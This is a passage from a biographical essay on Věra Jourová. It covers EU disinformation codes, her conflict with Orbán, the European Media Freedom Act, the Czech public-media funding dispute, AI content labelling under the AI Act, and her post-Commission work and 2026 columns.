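Critics accused Jourová of censorship from the start. In a June 2020 debate, the Belgian MEP Filip De Man spoke of "disguised censorship" and questioned the independence of the fact-checkers the EU wanted to support, according to Agence Europe's *Josep Borrell and Věra Jourová, accused of “disguised censorship”*. When she visited Silicon Valley before the 2024 European elections, the think tank MCC Brussels said she was there to press companies to control what people could say online. The European Conservative, which reported this, is openly hostile to her, and MCC Brussels belongs to a college that Orbán's government endowed.

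Their argument deserves an answer regardless of who makes it. A European government that banned a false but lawful opinion would have to defend the ban in court. The Commission can instead tell a company that such opinions are a "systemic risk", invite it to sign a code and remind it of fines of up to 6% of its turnover. If the company then removes a post, it does so under its own rules, as it does under the hate speech code, so the user has no official order to challenge. Officials and fact-checkers can also be wrong. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the coronavirus was man-made, but it stopped in May because scientists and governments were taking the possibility of a laboratory accident seriously.

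American politicians also complained that pressure from Brussels can affect what Americans read at home, because most large platforms are American and prefer one set of rules for the whole world. Vice-President JD Vance attacked European policy on these grounds in Munich in February 2025, and Republicans in Congress later treated the voluntary codes as part of a long campaign to censor Americans. In December 2025 the US government barred Breton and four European campaigners against hate speech and disinformation from entering the country. Jourová was not among them. An open letter published by the Czech Pirate Party objected that Washington had acted without judicial process (Piráti, *Open Letter to the President of the European Commission*, 2026).

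"We must not create ministries of truth," Jourová said in June 2020 in her *Speech of Vice President Věra Jourová on countering disinformation amid COVID-19*, adding that she had lived in communist Czechoslovakia long enough to know why. She wanted platforms to give users more reliable information and expose organised manipulation. She wanted independent professionals to do the fact-checking, because she had never wanted Mark Zuckerberg to be the arbiter of truth. The action plan accordingly states that its measures cannot restrict access to legal content. Henna Virkkunen, who took over digital policy after Jourová's term, told Euronews much the same about the DSA: "We are not regulating the content at all."

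Jourová's side has the better case on the law itself. The DSA does not make any lawful statement illegal, and it requires platforms to explain removals to users and offer an appeal. The 2016 hate speech code lacked both protections.

Her account of how the policy worked in practice is less convincing. In the same speech she welcomed the removal of "millions of pieces" of potentially harmful content, such as advice to drink bleach. In 2023 the Commission cited TikTok's removal of 140,635 videos for breaking its misinformation rules as an example of what platforms had done under the code (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Disinformation*). Some of those videos were surely dangerous, but many were probably legal. So the Commission encouraged companies to take down lawful speech, even if it never ordered them to. But the critics exaggerate how much force it used. X left the code and Google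 rejected part of it, and neither has paid a fine for doing so.

### The dispute with Orbán

Jourová's other main task, the rule of law, brought her into conflict with Hungary. In September 2020 she told *Der Spiegel* that Prime Minister Viktor Orbán was building a "sick democracy" and criticised the lack of a free press. Orbán wrote to von der Leyen to demand Jourová's resignation, arguing that she had violated the Commission's role as a "neutral and objective institution". His government also suspended all contact with her. A Commission spokesperson replied that Jourová had the president's "full trust", as Stolton reported.

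Two days after Orbán's letter, Jourová presented the Commission's first annual report on the rule of law in all the member states. In it, the Commission raised concerns about the Hungarian media and judiciary. According to Stolton, a foundation run by people close to Orbán had gathered some 476 media outlets since 2018.

Orbán's complaint had some merit, since "sick" is a political word and the Commission also has to judge governments fairly. But a commissioner can treat governments impartially without being neutral about the values in the EU treaties, and promoting those values was Jourová's job. Orbán, who stayed in power until 2026, had his real leverage in his veto over the EU's long-term budget, which he used for a few weeks that autumn. In December 2022 the EU governments suspended €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds because of corruption risks. Jourová had supported using money as a sanction,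 but the budget commissioner handled the case.

### The European Media Freedom Act

The report of 2020 could describe what had happened to the Hungarian press, but the Commission had little law with which to do anything about it. In September 2022 it therefore proposed the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA). Parliament and the member states adopted the law in 2024, and most of it has applied since August 2025. Its main rules are these:

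- Governments may not interfere in editorial decisions, and they may use spyware against journalists only in narrowly defined cases.
- Public service media must have adequate, sustainable and predictable funding. Their heads must be chosen openly and can lose their posts early only in exceptional cases.
- Media companies must disclose their owners, and public bodies must publish what they spend on advertising in each outlet.
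- National authorities must examine how large media mergers would affect the diversity of opinion.
- The largest platforms must normally give a recognised media outlet 24 hours to respond before they remove its content for breaking their rules.

Jourová later said in an interview with the Czech weekly Respekt, published as *Evropský zákon na ochranu médií jsem šila na míru Orbánovi*, that she had "tailored" the law to Orbán. The description fits, since his government had exempted the pro-Orbán foundation from merger control, placed state advertising mostly with friendly outlets and turned the public broadcaster into its mouthpiece. Researchers had also found Pegasus spyware on Hungarian journalists' phones. Jourová added in the same headline that the law was now proving useful at home.

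She meant the plans of Babiš, who had returned as prime minister in December 2025. His government wants to abolish the fees that households and companies pay for Czech Television and Czech Radio and fund both broadcasters from the state budget. The coalition points out that only ten of the 27 EU countries still charge such fees, although the culture ministry admits that state funding increases the risk of political pressure (Novinky, *Evropa mediální poplatky opouští, ďábel je ale v detailu*). The bill passed its first reading on 24 October 2026 at 4:36 in the morning, before all the deputies who wanted to speak had done so. The Commission had already written to Prague about the plans and remained in contact with the Czech authorities, according to Zachová (2026, *Komise zkoumá plány vlády na financování veřejnoprávních médií*).

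Jourová accepts that a state budget can pay for public media, but in her Respekt column of 12 November 2026 she argued that in Czech conditions the change was a step towards political control. She judged the bill by the EMFA's standard and found that it cut funding drastically, made the change hastily and gave no clear source for the money. Even the culture minister, Oto Klempíř, thought deputies should start work on the Czech law implementing the EMFA before going further with the funding bill (Plevák, *Klempíř*, 2026).

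On 25 November the European Parliament voted by 442 to 158, with 47 abstentions, to call on the Czech government to amend the bill. Rožánek explains in *Europarlament chce záruky pro ČT a rozhlas* that MEPs objected to a cut they put at 15% and to the broadcasters' dependence on a yearly budget vote. They did not ask the government to keep the fees, since the EMFA leaves the method of funding to each country. Before the vote, Babiš had said that the payments would be mandatory spending, with terms he hoped to keep unchanged until 2030, and that they would rise once inflation reached 6%, not 10% as first planned. These changes would make the funding more predictable but would not make it adequate, and he declined to say whether the amounts would go up.

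Jourová was less enthusiastic about the resolution than her column might suggest. Two days after the vote, on Radiožurnál's *Jourová* (2026), she called such resolutions political appeals without legal force. She said this one seemed designed to suggest that the Czech Republic was undergoing "Orbanisation", and its hint at financial consequences reminded her of earlier texts on Hungary. The coalition plans to hold the second reading in January 2027.

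## Generative AI, and her work after the Commission

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, five months after companies signed the strengthened disinformation code. The code contained a short commitment on deepfakes, but it mostly referred companies to the EU's future AI Act, which was still years from applying. By the spring of 2023, anyone could make a convincing fake picture in seconds, such as those of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket and of smoke from an explosion near the Pentagon.

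### The labelling call of June 2023

On 5 June 2023 Jourová told reporters in Brussels that those of the code's 44 signatories that had built generative AI into their services, such as Microsoft with Bing Chat and Google with Bard, should add safeguards so that "malicious actors" could not use them to produce disinformation. She said signatories whose services might spread AI-generated disinformation should introduce technology "to recognise such content and clearly label this to users", according to Al Jazeera's *AI-generated content should be labelled, EU commissioner says*. Both requests applied to Google, which owns YouTube, and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn.

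Her wording left some doubt about what the labels should cover. In the statement to reporters, "such content" meant AI-generated disinformation. In the version the Commission posted on Twitter, quoted in The Decoder's *EU commissioner calls for AI content labeling, but it'll be tough*, platforms should recognise and label "AI content" in general. Under this broader reading, platforms would only have to establish where content came from, not decide whether it is false, but they would also label many harmless pictures. Most of what Jourová said that day fits the broader reading.

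Birchard (2023) reported in *AI content* that she wanted labelling to start "now — immediately". She also asked the signatories to set up a separate track on generative AI within the code, according to ETCentric's *EU Urges Tech Companies to Label All AI-Generated Content*. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring her requests. The DSA, which began to bind the largest platforms that August, lists marking deepfakes as one way to reduce risks but leaves platforms some choice of measures.

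### Machines and free speech

Jourová wrote on Twitter the same day that "freedom of speech belongs to humans, not machines." By her argument, the right to free expression protects people, not chatbots, so a rule about a chatbot's output does not limit anyone's right.

The first two steps are sound, but the conclusion does not follow, because people also speak through machines. A week earlier, the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, had opened a speech to parliament with a passage written by ChatGPT (Chan, 2023, *Europe calls for tech companies to fight disinformation by labeling AI-generated content*). Frederiksen chose the passage, delivered it and answered for it, so it was her speech. A cartoonist who generates a picture of a minister, or a migrant who uses a chatbot to write a complaint in good Czech, is also speaking, so a ban on any of these uses would restrict a person's speech.

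Labels restrict people much less than bans. Frederiksen lost nothing by telling her audience what she had done, and a reader who knows that a photograph is synthetic can still look at it. Jourová's real argument for labelling is that people should not be deceived about what they are seeing, which holds whether or not machines have rights. Her slogan is more dangerous as an argument for removing content, since almost any text may soon be partly AI-generated. The slogan doesn't specify how much machine content makes a text count as AI-generated, and The Decoder asked whether the threshold would be 100%, 51% or 10%.

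She has kept to this position since leaving office. In an interview with the Greek newspaper To Vima, she said that extending free speech to bots and AI would end not only democracy but society itself, and that the EU protects the speech of "real people, with real identities". Her point is strongest against networks of automated accounts that pretend to be thousands of separate citizens. Taken literally, though, "real identities" would exclude anonymous writers, whom European law also protects.

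### Why detection is harder than marking

A platform that receives an unmarked text or picture has to guess its origin from traces in the content. These traces differ between models and change when a new model comes out. The platform can also miss artificial content or wrongly label a person's work as artificial, and such false labels do harm.

OpenAI's detector shows how quickly such errors add up. In January 2023 the company reported that the detector caught 26% of AI-written texts in a test and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If a platform applied it to 1,000 posts, of which 100 were AI-written, it would correctly flag 26 and wrongly flag 81, so about three out of four labels would be false. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because of its low accuracy.

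The company that runs the generator can make its output identifiable by attaching a signed record of origin to the file or hiding a watermark in the content. For text, a watermarking program uses a secret key to favour certain words wherever the model could equally well choose others. Anyone with the key can then check whether those words appear more often than they would by chance.

Marks also have weaknesses. A screenshot doesn't keep the attached record, rewriting a text can destroy its watermark, and people who run open models on their own computers can switch marking off. A mark is good evidence that content came from AI, but its absence proves very little.

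Jourová's request to the platforms depended largely on detection, the harder of the two. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Birchard that there was no guarantee companies could detect AI content in real time and that the result would probably be "far from 100%". Jourová said Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reassured her. She said that when she asked him whether Google had developed the technology fast enough, he answered yes, but added that the company was still improving it. His qualified answer was weak support for her request for immediate labels.

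By 26 September 2023 she was a little more patient with the platforms. She commended them for "starting to put in place safeguards" that told users when content was synthetic, but urged them to "intensify" their efforts before elections, according to Akin's *Signatories to the Code of Practice on Disinformation Fight Online Disinformation* (2023). TikTok, for example, had just introduced a label that users could add to their own AI-generated videos. She met OpenAI in Brussels the same day to discuss labelling. She said users needed to know they were looking at the work of "a machine, not a brain", according to Agence Europe's *With war in Ukraine and upcoming elections, major platforms are stepping up*.

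Two days later, just before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording spread on Facebook in which the liberal party leader Michal Šimečka and a journalist seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Both immediately said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. Voluntary labels work for honest users, but the people Jourová worried about most, including whoever made this recording, have every reason to avoid them.

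### In charge of digital policy, September to December 2023

By then Jourová had a larger role in technology policy. Margrethe Vestager went on unpaid leave on 5 September 2023 to run for president of the European Investment Bank. The National (2023) reported that Didier Reynders took over Vestager's competition portfolio and Jourová took over the digital one. The European Commission gave Jourová "steering and coordination responsibility" for digital policy, but Breton kept the department that had drafted the AI Act.

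The job was important because Parliament and the member states were in the last months of negotiating the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as software that selects job applicants. The negotiators disagreed over how many uses should count as high-risk.

Jourová wanted to keep the list short at first. "There should not be paranoia in assessing the risks of AI," she told the *Financial Times* on 3 October, as quoted in PYMNTS's *EU Official*. She thought lawmakers should leave out uses that did not yet look dangerous and add them later if they proved to be. The Commission's 2021 draft already worked this way, since it let the Commission extend the list without a new law. She was defending that design against pressure for a longer list.

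A few days later she was in Kyoto to launch a consultation on a voluntary code for companies developing generative AI, according to EU Reporter's *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum* (2023). The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies in which the EU also takes part, adopted the code on 30 October. Under the code, developers should use watermarks or similar techniques to mark AI-generated content where technically feasible.

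In November she faced the opposite complaint, that the EU was regulating too much. Ireland's trade minister, Simon Coveney, warned at a Brussels conference that the law's definitions and guardrails could be out of date "within months, never mind years". Jourová replied in Euronews' *EU risks going too far, too soon on AI regulation* (2023) that legislators had always waited to see how a technology developed and had always been late. She said they now knew enough about the possible risks and called the AI Act "proportionate and necessary".

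Coveney was partly right. The 2021 draft contained no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so negotiators had to add them. In 2026 the EU also postponed the duties for high-risk systems from that August to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. But waiting would not have solved the problem he raised, because the technology has kept changing. A law suits changing technology better if it includes a list that officials can update.

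Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act late on 8 December 2023. The same day, EU finance ministers chose Spain's Nadia Calviño to lead the European Investment Bank, and Vestager returned to her post. Jourová had spoken for the act, which others had written, during most of the final negotiations.

### Labelling becomes law

Article 50 of the AI Act contains the labelling rules. Providers are the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. Deployers are those who use the systems in their work, such as a publisher, a political party or a public authority. Under the Act, a deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered by AI that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

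| Who | Duty | Main exceptions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots and similar systems | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial | Tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
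| Deployers who produce deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | Evident art, satire and fiction need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployers who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that the text is artificial | Texts that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

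The December date comes from an amendment that took effect in late July 2026. The Commission had proposed giving existing systems until February 2027, but Parliament and the member states settled on a shorter delay. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The exception for edited text largely satisfies the objection to Jourová's slogan. If an AI system drafts a newspaper article on the budget and an editor checks it and takes responsibility for it, the newspaper does not have to label it, however much of the wording the system produced. The law treats the article as the newspaper's own speech. The newspaper would still have to label a deepfake video of the finance minister, because a viewer could mistake it for a recording of a real event.

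The AI Act's duty to label deepfakes falls on deployers, which leaves gaps. Someone who posts a deepfake for private, non-professional reasons is not a deployer and does not have to label it. Platforms that merely host the video are not normally deployers either, and their duties come from the DSA. Jourová was therefore imprecise when she told To Vima that the AI Act obliges online platforms to guarantee transparency.

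The Commission's draft already required labels on deepfakes in April 2021, when few people outside the field had heard of generative AI, so the rules did not originate with her call of June 2023. The duty on providers to mark their output entered the law during the negotiations, which she helped to coordinate for three months. She made labelling better known and pressed companies to start before the law required it.

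On 10 June 2026, less than two months before the first duties applied, the European Commission published a voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The code gives providers and deployers practical steps for complying (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). For companies that sign, enforcement will concentrate on whether they follow the code (European Commission, *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, 2026). Jourová had used a similar model for disinformation, attaching a voluntary code to a binding law. However, a company that refuses to sign the AI code must still mark its output, whereas the DSA never required anyone to fact-check.

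The drafters had to deal with questions her call had left open. The European Commission reported that participants in one working group debated degrees of AI involvement and exceptions for content that deceives nobody, and worried about "information fatigue". If half the pictures on a page carry a label, readers may stop noticing the labels, or assume that every unlabelled picture is genuine.

### Leaving ANO and returning to Prague

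Jourová left ANO in 2024, shortly before the end of her term. She announced on X that membership was incompatible with her plans for an academic career, and Babiš called the parting amicable, according to Radio Prague International's *Outgoing Vice-President of the European Commission Věra Jourová leaving ANO*. The party's change of European allies may also have influenced her decision, though she did not give this as a reason. ANO had left the liberal group in the European Parliament on 21 June, as reported in Agence Europe's *Seven members of Czech party ANO 2011 leave Renew Europe group*. It then founded a new alliance with the Austrian far right and the party of Orbán, who had demanded Jourová's resignation as commissioner.

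In January 2025 she became vice-rector of Charles University for human resources and new technologies. She had two degrees from the university and told its magazine, UK Forum, that she owed the university everything she had achieved. On AI, she wanted to keep students' use of it from undermining fair education, find uses for it in running the university, and get research teams into leading projects in Europe and overseas. She also worked on protecting research from foreign states that try to steal it, and wanted the university to help shape EU research policy instead of just applying for grants. The rector who appointed her, Milena Králíčková, has since stepped down after four years.

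Jourová also joined the foreign policy advisers of President Petr Pavel, a retired general who had beaten Babiš in the 2023 presidential election. Pavel asked her about election manipulation at their first meeting and took notes for an hour, which she told UK Forum no other head of state had done. Respekt introduced her as the president's current adviser when it interviewed her about Babiš and the public media. The post gives her access to the president but no power to make decisions, and the Czech president himself has limited powers over policy.

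In June 2026 she was in Madrid to help Club de Madrid, an organisation of former presidents and prime ministers, prepare a report on liberal democracy and international cooperation. The group planned to present the report's recommendations at the United Nations in September. She thought the UN was the right body for problems that no country or region can solve alone, but conceded that people had good reason to call it toothless.

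### Her columns of 2026

She wrote about that meeting on 23 June in a column for Respekt, *Čekáme na AI Černobyl, ale nemusíme* ("We are waiting for an AI Chernobyl, but we don't have to"). The title implies that governments will act only after a disaster. She names the dominance of digital technology and AI "without rules and safety guarantees" as one of several global problems. She writes that people around the world are increasingly nervous about a technology that is hard to control and might turn against its creators.

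As evidence, she cites a joint appeal to leaders by the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. She writes that it followed the Trump administration's decision to block foreign states from using Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic. She took this as a serious warning that the same technology can both strengthen cyber defence and make attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated.

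The tone is far from her 2023 warning against "paranoia", but the two positions are compatible. In 2023 she was discussing which ordinary uses of AI deserved strict rules, and she said that lawmakers should add dangerous uses as they appeared. By June 2026 she could point to a specific danger, AI-assisted cyberattacks. Labels do nothing about these, since a victim gains little from knowing that AI wrote the code.

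On 26 August she wrote about social media in *Nenechejme si (technologickými firmami) mlátit děti!* ("Let's not allow (technology companies) to beat our children!"). She recalls leaving Prague by bus on 18 November 1989, the day after police beat student demonstrators, including her cousins. When she saw Wenceslas Square full of people, she hoped parents would no longer let the communists beat their children. She admits that the comparison with technology companies probably "limps on both legs" and calls it somewhat unfair to blame social networks for all the world's miseries.

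She writes that she had long hoped society would try to free itself from the grip of algorithms out of self-preservation. "I was wrong," she says, as no public reaction strong enough to change the balance of power had come. She does not say that her own codes or laws failed, but much of her policy relied on people using better information. Labels, fact-checks and the names of those who pay for advertisements help only if users read them and can act on what they learn.

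She is more pessimistic about technology than about voters. In To Vima she called Donald Trump's alliance with the technology giants a "monstrous concentration" of power and said there was little time left to stop AI from dictating who becomes president or prime minister. On 21 September, after the far-right AfD's apparent victory in the German state of Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, she was reluctant to agree that democracy itself was under threat. In *Demokracie čeká na pořádný upgrade a čerstvé hlavy* ("Democracy is waiting for a proper upgrade and fresh minds"), she calls that judgement too strong and too simple, and says the AfD's voters made an undoubtedly democratic choice.
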